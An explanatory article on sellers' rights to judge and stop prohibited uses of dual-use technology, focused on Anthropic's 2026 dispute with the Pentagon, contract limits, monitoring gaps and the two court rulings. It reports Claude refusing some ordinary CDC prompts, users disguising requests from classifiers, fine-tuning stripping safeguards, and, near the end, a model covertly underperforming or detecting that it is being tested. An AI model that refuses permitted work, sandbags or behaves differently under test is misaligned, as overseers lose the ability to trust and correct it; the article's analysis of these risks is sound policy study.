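# Sellers' rights to judge and stop prohibited uses of dual-use technology

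## What it means for a seller to judge how a buyer uses its product

Some companies that sell technology with both civilian and military uses forbid certain uses by contract, and keep the right to decide whether a customer has broken the rule and to stop serving that customer. Governments that sell weapons or license sensitive exports hold comparable rights over foreign buyers. The subject drew wide attention in 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, got into a dispute with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) over two limits on military use. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the dispute as ongoing in November 2026.

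Suppose a contract bans "mass surveillance". The customer, an intelligence agency, buys the location records of several million phones from data brokers and uses the seller's software to search them for people who visited a particular building. The seller believes this is mass surveillance, but the agency says it is a targeted search of lawfully bought data. Someone must decide which of them is right.

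The law offers a seller limited help. The legal commentator Wittes (2026) points out in *The Situation* that "mass surveillance" is not a technical term in American surveillance law. On his account, it covers both legal practices, such as filming everyone who walks up to the Pentagon's doors and matching their faces against images of known terrorists, and flagrantly illegal ones, such as intercepting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants. He also asks whether a ban on mass surveillance covers only the collection of data or its analysis as well. He proposes banning covert bulk collection and leaving analysis alone. Under that reading, the agency in the example would break the rule if it used the software to gather the phone records, but not if it used the software only to search them.

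Better drafting can reduce disputes over what a contract prohibits, but it doesn't eliminate them. In March 2026, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording to their contract to cover commercially purchased personal data, as reproduced in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Under the new wording, the Pentagon shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance. Tillipman, a procurement scholar, notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the parties may still argue over whether the ban covers information about Americans that is collected incidentally during another task. A senior US official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) argued that Anthropic's limits left considerable grey area, and that the military could not work with a supplier if it had to negotiate individual uses.

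### Dual use, end use and the right to decide

Dual-use technology means goods, software or services that have both civilian and military (or policing) uses. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the EU regulation, defines dual-use items as those, including software, with both civil and military uses. The US export agency, BIS, describes them as commercial items that also have military or "proliferation" applications, the latter meaning a role in the spread of weapons such as nuclear arms. The definition here includes policing because the EU rules also cover surveillance products that a buyer is likely to use for internal repression, whether or not an army is involved.

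End use is what the final user does with the product. EU exporters who apply for a licence must state both the end use and who the final user is. A seller can check a customer's identity once, before the sale, but the customer may later change how it uses the product. For example, a police force that bought face-recognition software to find missing children can use it to identify people at a demonstration the following week.

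An adjudication right is a contract party's right to make a binding decision about whether a use was prohibited. Any seller may form an opinion about what its customer is doing, but a seller with an adjudication right can bind the customer to that opinion, at least until a court or an arbitrator overturns it.

Restrictions on how buyers use a product are ordinary. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) gives limits by region, by industry and on use by children as everyday examples. When the US government buys commercial software on commercial terms, the seller's standard conditions are the default starting point, as Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*. Those conditions include the seller's usage policy, which lists the permitted and prohibited uses that the customer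 accepts by contract. The dispute is only about whether a private company may decide that a government's lawful use is off limits.

### Four powers in one right

The seller's right consists of four powers: writing the rule, seeing the use, deciding whether the use broke the rule, and stopping it. A company that runs a public chatbot usually holds all four. It drafts the usage policy, scans conversations, decides which ones break the policy, and closes accounts. Sales to governments and sales abroad tend to divide these powers among different parties.

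A seller that judges how its product is used may not have written the rules it applies. For an EU company that exports machine tools, legislators set the main prohibitions on use when they required a licence for dual-use items intended for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The customer can also write part of a rule. OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes the Department policy.

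A seller may have to rely on outsiders to learn how a buyer uses its product. The US government supplies weapons to many foreign armies on stated conditions, but Pentagon officials told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that they learn of misuse primarily from third-party reports. These reports come from journalists, aid workers and local monitors, who are not parties to the agreement.

The customer often decides whether its own use is allowed. Tillipman reads OpenAI's contract as making the government "the first and often only interpreter in the moment", because the contract's limits refer to existing law and Pentagon policy. When the seller does judge a use, it may do so in advance, when the customer asks for an exception, or afterwards, when it learns what happened. Military customers object most sharply to advance rulings, since an operation may have to wait for the answer.

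A seller can keep the power to stop a use even when the buyer is the first to interpret the rule. Under OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, the Pentagon interprets the rule first. But OpenAI runs the service from the cloud and keeps what it calls full discretion over its safety stack (the filters, classifiers and monitoring around the model), so it can block a request.

### Ways of stopping a use

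"Stopping" covers several quite different acts, and they differ most in who performs them and how soon they take effect.

| Way of stopping | Who acts | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the product | Software that the seller trained or runs | Before the use, one request at a time |
| Suspension | The seller | At once, if the seller controls the service; service can resume |
| Termination | The seller | After any notice period; the contract ends |
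| Withholding updates or spare parts | The seller or its government | Gradually, as the product ages or wears out |
| Damages claim | A court or arbitrator, at the seller's request | Often months or years after the use |
| Penalty imposed by a state | A regulator or prosecutor | After an investigation |

A refusal by the product is the only entry in the table that regularly comes before the harm. It is also crude, because the software responds to the wording of a request and may have no information about the person making it. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which nobody had accused of breaking a rule. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and Anthropic worked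 with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Refusals can also be removed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI models in use, finds that fine-tuning (further training by whoever holds the model) removes the safeguards inside a model, although controls on the platform around it can survive.

Suspension and termination both cut off the service, but a suspended customer can get it back by changing what it is doing, so the seller keeps some influence over it. Termination ends that influence and can't undo the customer's conduct, which, Tillipman notes, has already occurred by the time a seller terminates. She adds that even termination may fail against a state that depends on the product, citing a Washington Post report that the US administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

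Withholding parts or updates works well when a product wears out, as a fighter aircraft eventually stops flying without spare parts. An AI model does not wear out in that way. The district court found that a deployed Claude model is static and cannot degrade on its own, and that Anthropic cannot patch it like conventional software but must train a new model to replace it. A customer denied the next model would therefore keep a working old one, which would lose value only as rivals' models improved. Buyers still worry that sellers will withhold updates. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes the risk that a vendor's policies, update decisions or withdrawal of service will change what a military can in practice decide to do, and cites procurement guidance that stresses control over versions and the right to roll back to an earlier one.

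Damages are a poor remedy for a seller whose product is misused. Courts award money for loss, and a seller whose software helped to build a surveillance database has usually lost little that a court can measure. In US government contracting, the seller may also have to keep performing during the dispute. States can impose penalties under public law, whether or not the seller is willing to act against a paying customer. A regulator can fine an exporter or refuse its next licence, but it cannot easily switch off a product that a foreign ministry is using.

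### How the form of delivery settles what a seller can see and stop

Much of this is fixed before any dispute begins, by the way the product reaches the customer.

When a provider serves an AI model from its own cloud, every request passes through computers that the provider controls. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that many AI companies already check this traffic with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into permitted and prohibited kinds. The provider can block a single request, close an account or change the filters overnight. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits. That claim seems too strong for limits that depend on the user's purpose. A classifier sorts requests by their text, and a request to match two lists of names looks much the same whether it comes from a payroll office or an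 intelligence agency. The 2026 paper also warns that users can disguise what they are doing from such classifiers.

A seller is much less able to judge how its model is used when the model runs inside a customer's closed network for classified work. The district court's findings on Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, describe this most clearly. Once Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot view the prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. A monitoring tool assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the tool cannot intervene. The court called the usage policy a "purely contractual" limit. The seller controls only how it trains the model before delivery and whether it supplies another one. If a contractor has built the model into its own platform, that contractor stands between the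 seller and the user, has its own contract, and may see more of how the model is used.

Technical fixes may not close this gap when the customer is a state. Ansari finds that fifteen of his twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement rely on technology already in commercial use. But they are ready only if whoever runs the model cooperates, and he rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

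A supplier can at least send an inspector to check a physical item after delivery. US law requires a monitoring programme that gives reasonable assurance, as far as practicable, that recipients use certain defence items for the purposes for which they received them. The officials who run the Pentagon's programme, Golden Sentry, told GAO that it is not designed to verify use. Its inspectors check that the recipient still has the equipment and guards it properly. Counting the missiles in a depot does not show them where the missing ones landed. The Pentagon adapted its checks to wartime conditions in Ukraine, but GAO reported in 2024 that the Pentagon had not formally assessed whether the adapted approach worked. To stop a use at this stage, a supplier has to withhold things the item will need later, such as parts or ammunition.

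The seller of a service that needs a continuous signal, such as satellite internet, can easily stop a customer's use but has limited knowledge of what that use is. The operator must know which terminal it is serving and roughly where that terminal is for the link to work, so it can cut service by account or by area within minutes. But it does not need to know what the traffic is for, and the customer can encrypt the content. A field hospital and a drone unit in the same district may depend on the same kind of terminal. With a broadcast signal such as satellite navigation, the receiver only receives, so the operator does not learn who is using the signal.

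### Three questions for every case

Three questions make it possible to compare arrangements as different as an AI contract and a missile sale: who judges whether a use broke the rule, what information they base the judgment on, and what power they have to enforce it. Who writes the rule affects who judges, because a rule written by reference to a government's own laws and policies tends to leave the judging to that government.

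A seller that may terminate for breach but cannot see how its product is used must wait for a press report, a contractor's remark or the customer's own admission, and it may never learn of the breach. If it can see the breach but can only claim money, the prohibited use continues. Tillipman concludes that enforcement of AI contracts depends in practice less on their terms than on the technical controls that the vendor can maintain after deployment. Those controls can also restrict more than the contract does. OpenAI's filters, for example, might block a use that its contract permits as a lawful purpose, and it is unclear from the published excerpts which would prevail.

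Rights that exist only on paper still have some effect. A customer with lawyers and auditors may keep to a term that nobody outside could enforce, and a written term turns a disagreement about policy into a possible breach of contract, with whatever remedies the parties agreed on. The Pentagon evidently took the written terms seriously. In a March 2026 memorandum that the district court quotes, its officials argued that Anthropic might disable its model in the middle of an operation, but they also objected separately to terms that "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law".

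## Anthropic's two limits on military use of Claude

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers. Throughout, Anthropic's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting software choose and attack people without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the uncontested facts in her August 2026 order, which is the fullest public account of the dispute.

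By January 2026 the Pentagon's version of the usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. The government showed no alarm about the two remaining limits. While they were in force, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then cleared it for top secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later Anthropic and the government's central purchasing agency announced a deal to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

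The journalist Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that classified users accessed Claude through Amazon's top-secret cloud and a platform run by Palantir, a military software company. The companies that ran such platforms for the Pentagon agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. To find out how a military unit was using Claude, Anthropic had to ask the Pentagon or one of these contractors.

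### What Anthropic could see and stop

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Claude Gov keeps the training, which Anthropic completes before delivery, and the policy. Of the safeguards, it keeps only the monitor whose risk scores Anthropic cannot read.

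The district court described a process in which Anthropic gives a trained model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and the Pentagon and the cloud companies then test its security and run their own evaluations. These evaluations use prompts that imitate the intended uses and compare the answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic answers questions and requests but neither runs nor supervises the tests. Once the Pentagon has deployed the model, Anthropic can no longer monitor or control it. Any replacement must pass the same tests.

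Anthropic's executives supplied most of this evidence, and they had a motive to describe the company as powerless, since the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage military systems. But the Pentagon did not contradict them, though it had the technical staff to do so. On 17 March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, told the court in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped the claim. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

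The government's concern had shifted to Anthropic's one technical power, training the next model. The government argued that the company might secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a future version. Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model and decides when to deploy it. Through the same tests, the Pentagon would presumably notice if Anthropic openly trained a model to enforce the limits, for example by refusing certain targeting tasks, and could then reject the model.

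The Next Web reported that in June 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. His answer fits the court's findings. A company that receives neither prompts nor risk scores cannot work out how a target was put on a list, even after the strike becomes public.

Anthropic's lack of information also weakens one of its assurances. In *Brief of Petitioner*, filed with the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) said Amodei had told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed a military operation. That may well be true, but Anthropic would have learned of such a case only if the Pentagon or a contractor had reported it.

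### The negotiations and the missile question

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two limits. From December to early March, Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into all Pentagon AI contracts.

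A meeting on 4 December 2025 later became central to the Pentagon's case. Michael declared to the court that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. In the March memorandum that justified action against the company, he had described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

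Albergotti reported what appears to be the same conversation in more detail. Michael asked Amodei whether, if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States, Anthropic would refuse to let Claude help stop them because of its ban on autonomous weapons. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

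Judge Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits. She traced Michael's phrase about an approval role to Anthropic's offer to permit an exception, but did not decide what Amodei had said at the meeting. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had never asked for an approval role.

The two versions describe different contracts. In one, the contract exempts missile defence, so the officer on duty can act on that exemption. In the other, the contract bans autonomous weapons unless the seller grants an exception on request, so the seller has to decide before each use, perhaps only minutes beforehand. Michael's anger is understandable if he thought he had heard the second proposal. The emails and draft language that the government itself submitted to the court support Anthropic's account of what it asked for in writing.

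A written exemption would not have fully removed the Pentagon's worry. It would have covered only the situations its drafters foresaw, and in any other emergency an officer would still have had to choose between asking Anthropic and risking a breach. Even on Michael's account, though, the duty to call would have been purely legal, because the model would have run whether or not anyone called.

### The question about a military operation

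The second episode began during active military operations, when, according to Michael's memorandum, Anthropic's leadership questioned a use of Claude that its existing contract with a main contractor "clearly permitted". Michael later told the court that an unnamed executive had made the comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software.

The court order does not name the operation or the software company. Based on press reports, the operation was probably the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, in January 2026, and the company was probably Palantir. According to Albergotti, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played in the raid. A senior Palantir executive took the question as a sign of disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had expressed concern.

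The district court found little in the record to support the Pentagon's reading. The documents did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task, objected on moral or legal grounds, or had some other worry. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic had taken to stop the use. The Pentagon also did not dispute that Amodei had told it Anthropic had no objection to the use before it took any action against the company.

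Both sides therefore agreed that the contract allowed what the military had done. They disagreed about whether Anthropic should have asked a contractor about it. A seller that cannot see how customers use its product has few ways to find out whether they are respecting a limit, and asking a contractor is one of them. But the Pentagon thought that a supplier that asked about one operation afterward might object to the next one beforehand. The contractor had its own military business to protect and passed the question on to the Pentagon. Other AI companies may conclude from this that it is safer not to ask contractors how the military uses their products.

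### The case for the limits

Anthropic defended the ban on lethal autonomous warfare mainly as a judgment about its product. A language model can give answers its makers did not intend, and this is more dangerous when it acts with little supervision. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do this kind of work reliably. A mistake could kill American troops or civilians. In an email of 15 January 2026, he wrote that the proposed safeguards came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

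The Pentagon could reply that it tests every model itself on its intended tasks and can judge reliability at least as well as the seller. Anthropic's argument is strongest where its engineers know of rare failures that such tests would miss, but those failures are hard to demonstrate to a customer who hasn't seen them.

Amodei defended the ban on mass surveillance on different grounds, arguing that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". An agency that buys location data on millions of people may be acting lawfully, but for years the number of analysts it could employ limited what it learned from such data. If software can do the analysts' work, the agency can learn far more about each person from the same lawful purchase. On this view, a promise to stay within the law protects Americans poorly, because legislators wrote the law when such analysis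 was impractical. Amodei was concerned about reliability here too, because Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

The case against autonomous weapons weakens as models become more reliable, and Amodei referred in his public statement of 26 February to what "today's technology" could safely do. More capable models, however, strengthen the case against mass surveillance until the law changes. Besides these technical grounds, Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values" and erode the purpose for which its founders created it. The Pentagon could fairly answer that a company's values do not entitle it to decide how much surveillance a democracy permits.

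Anthropic denied that it was claiming any such authority. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this account, the company was declining to sell a product for two purposes, and the Pentagon remained free to buy elsewhere.

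### The case against them

Michael stated the Pentagon's position in Fortune's *Emil Michael the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war* (2026), saying that no company can supply the military with AI and then forbid it to do a military's work. This position rests on an argument about democratic authority. Voters elect the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that writes the laws of surveillance and war, but they don't elect a software company's executives. A supplier that forbids a use Congress has left lawful therefore replaces the public's rule with its own. A Pentagon official told Albergotti that the department must follow all US laws regardless of Anthropic's usage policy. On this view, the limits would be unnecessary where the law already forbids a use and illegitimate where it doesn't.

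The Pentagon also had a practical objection. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," the same official said. Commanders plan and train around their tools, so they need to know before an operation how they may use them. After Judge Lin's decision, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the court had given too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful uses. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon.

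Vague wording makes this uncertainty worse. A US official had complained to Axios that the limits left a considerable grey area, and the missile question is an example. Software that fires an interceptor at an incoming warhead acts without a human decision, but its target is a machine. Whether that counts as lethal autonomous warfare depends on a definition that the phrase does not supply. An officer who is unsure might consult a lawyer or leave the tool unused. That delay or lost use would occur even if Anthropic never tried to enforce its terms.

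Judge Lin's findings weaken part of this case. Anthropic could not see or interrupt what the military did with Claude, so "control" overstates its position, and commanders had no reason to fear that it would switch Claude off in mid-operation. They did have reason to worry about breaching a contract, but it is hard to tell how much this worry hampered them. The limits had been in place for two years, and the judge noted that the Pentagon consistently praised Anthropic during that time.

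The argument from democratic authority is harder for Anthropic to answer because it does not depend on what the company could do. One answer is that neither side should have been writing these rules. According to Albergotti, the law and security publication Lawfare argued that Congress should set the terms, rather than leaving a defence secretary and a start-up's chief executive to negotiate them. Legislation would give the limits the public authority that Anthropic lacks. Until Congress acts, however, "all lawful uses" permits the uses that Anthropic thought the law had failed to foresee.

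### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei in Washington. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later gave the court an undisputed account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. At the end of the meeting he gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

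If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from certain procurement on security grounds, and would stop it from working with the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. The Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

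As Judge Lin observed, the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Using the Defense Production Act would have overridden Anthropic's limits but kept its customer, while the designation took the customer away and left the limits in place. Albergotti thought compulsion was more likely, and suggested that it might suit both sides because Anthropic could comply without having given in. He also noted that the company might challenge the act's use in court, for instance by arguing that it does not apply to software.

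Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day, at 3:47 pm, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that already relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea of compelling Anthropic to comply.

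Within hours, the central purchasing agency suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Pentagon also cancelled its agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Anthropic. But negotiations continued, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Judge Lin later found the measures unlawful, while the appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation in September 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

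A seller normally enforces a usage policy by threatening to cut off the customer. With the ban, the customer ended the relationship but ordered the seller to keep supplying the product during a phase-out. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic would continue its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. Anthropic had already offered to assist with a transition, so the order may have had little practical effect. But it indicates that a threat to withdraw would have achieved little against a government prepared to compel supply.

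The Pentagon's objections concerned future uses, and Anthropic never accused it of breaking either limit. Anthropic could not have found out on its own whether the Pentagon had done so. Its contract let it set limits but gave it almost no way to detect a breach, and no way to stop one on a model already in service. Its remaining leverage was the choice of whether to supply the next model, which mattered only while the Pentagon wanted one.

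## Two courts on whether a supplier's limits are a security risk

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. One statute lets a supplier take its challenge straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice, as Lawfare explains. The other has no such route, so Anthropic challenged that designation before Judge Lin, a trial judge in California. It filed both cases on 9 March 2026. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September.

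### The two statutes

Congress wrote 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a globalised computer industry had left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". In 2018 Congress gave every executive agency a similar power through 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

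| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may exclude a supplier | The defence secretary and the heads of the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage", add malicious functions "or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage", add malicious functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
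| What the exclusion reaches | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency may postpone in an urgent case |

Under either statute, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

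The wording matters for a company in Anthropic's position because an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system sounds like an enemy working in secret, while "any person" includes a friendly domestic supplier. "Manipulate" can also describe something innocent, as when a technician manipulates a control. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and lawyers often read a general word placed there as covering only things of the same kind as the items before it. On that reading, a supplier that announces its terms and keeps to them is not manipulating the system.

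Section 3252 also bars court review of some actions when the Pentagon limits disclosure of its determination. Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around this bar. In any case, the Pentagon filed its whole record on the public docket.

### Judge Lin's ruling

In his March memorandum, Under Secretary Michael argued that Anthropic's contract terms were themselves the security risk. He wrote that the company sought "an operational veto" by restricting the military beyond what the law requires, and that this met the definition in § 3252. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore had to decide whether a usage limit can count as sabotage or subversion.

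Judge Lin held that a supplier's limits can't count as a security risk under the statute. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a company that openly states its position on contract terms. She wrote that an "IT vendor does not become a potential adversary" by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on terms, even if the Pentagon trusts it less. If distrust were enough, the secretary could exclude any supplier he found difficult, and the conditions Congress placed on the power would have no effect.

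She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no evidence that anyone had considered one, and his six identical letters to congressional committees left out the discussion of alternatives that the statute requires. One obvious alternative was to remove Claude through ordinary procurement with Anthropic's help. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and dated it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

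The rest of her ruling concerned the Constitution. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech substantially motivated the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have acted the same way without the speech. It argued that refusing a contract term is not speech, and that it would have seen the same risk even if Anthropic had refused silently.

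Judge Lin rejected both arguments. Anthropic had spoken publicly about how far the government should use AI for surveillance and war, which is a matter of public concern even when it comes up in a contract negotiation. The limits had been in place for two years, yet she found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record from before the dispute reached the press. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. At the hearing, the judge asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

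The government's description of the danger also weakened its case. Its lawyers wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If so, signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed the risk, so Anthropic's refusal to sign could hardly explain the designation.

Judge Lin's finding on motive is more open to dispute than her reading of the statute. Anthropic formally refused and made its public statement on the same day, so it is hard to tell which the Pentagon was punishing. The government pointed out that it kept negotiating after the company spoke out. Judge Lin took this as a sign that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and then quietly strike a deal. The same facts would also be consistent with the Pentagon using the designation to pressure Anthropic into dropping its limits. That would still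 be a misuse of § 3252, but the motive would have more to do with the contract than with Anthropic's speech.

Judge Lin also ruled that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no notice and no chance to respond. The company learned the factual basis for the designation only through its lawsuit. Notice would have helped the Pentagon too, because Michael assumed in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and the company could readily have corrected him. Nine days before this ruling, in a case brought by Hesai, the D.C. Circuit had required the Pentagon to give such notice before labeling a company a "Chinese military company". Judge Lin saw no principled reason to treat Anthropic differently.

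Anthropic did not win on every point. The judge rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she cleared several agencies that had taken no final action. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The judges in Washington approached the case differently from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, in which they weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains vital AI during a war, and gave more weight to the military's interest. They did not yet say who was right. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate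 Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes them calling the questions "novel and difficult", including what counts as a supply chain risk under § 4713 and what is urgent enough to justify its shortened procedure.

The judges also asked whether Anthropic can affect its models "before or after" delivery. The law firm Jones Walker noted that Judge Lin had treated much the same factual point as decisive when she granted an injunction in March. But she had stressed what Anthropic could do after delivery, while the judges' question also covered training.

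At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao focused on how unpredictable the technology is. Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation a "spectacular overreach".

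The judges divided the same way in September. Katsas wrote the opinion in case No. 26-1049, and Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued integration into its systems was a national security risk under the statute (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

The majority read § 4713 to mean that "any person" may pose the risk, whatever their motive, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was hostile or meant harm. Anthropic had argued that it has no kill switch to turn Claude off once the Pentagon is running it. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, so it can influence what the military's software does without touching it after delivery. In the majority's view, the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology.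 It found that he had broken no limit in the statute "or the Constitution", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling. He argues that Congress's statements when it wrote the law point to different threats. Legislative history persuades some judges more than others, and Frazier concedes that it does not settle a case. But it helps in interpreting a broad word like "manipulate", which in its widest sense would cover every software supplier that decides how its product behaves.

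Judge Henderson, dissenting, would have held that Anthropic fell outside the definition. She distinguished manipulation from the honest, open enforcement of restrictions that a supplier has told its customer about. This distinction matters to a buyer because a military can plan around limits it knows about, or buy another tool, but can do neither about a change the seller has hidden. The weakness of her position is that a company could announce two limits in its contract and secretly train a third into its product. The Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic had done so, and the judges in effect disagreed about whether it needed such evidence.

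The two courts disagree partly because they applied different statutes. A judge could consistently hold that Anthropic is a "person" that might "manipulate" a system but not an "adversary" that might "subvert" one. The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because both involve the First Amendment and designations that arose from the same events. The D.C. Circuit's decision does not bind Judge Lin, whose rulings are appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

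### Is training a form of control?

The majority is right that a seller without a kill switch still has some influence. Anthropic decides what to train Claude to refuse, and that training still applies on networks the company cannot access. But training is an imprecise means of control. Anthropic has to settle the model's behaviour months ahead, without knowing which operations the military will use it for, and the Pentagon can examine the model before accepting it.

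That examination protects against some kinds of fault better than others. The Pentagon's testers would very likely notice a model that refused to rank targets, but they might miss one that ranked them slightly worse whenever the purpose conflicted with its training, because each poor answer would look like an ordinary error.

Judge Lin relied on the government having offered no evidence that its testing was inadequate. After OpenAI's report, that lack of evidence is less reassuring than it was in August. OpenAI measured the gap by giving the model matched tasks under two descriptions. Pentagon testers could do the same, with one description giving a permitted purpose and the other a purpose the supplier is known to dislike. This would not catch everything, particularly if a model could tell it was being tested, but it would check for the fault the majority feared.

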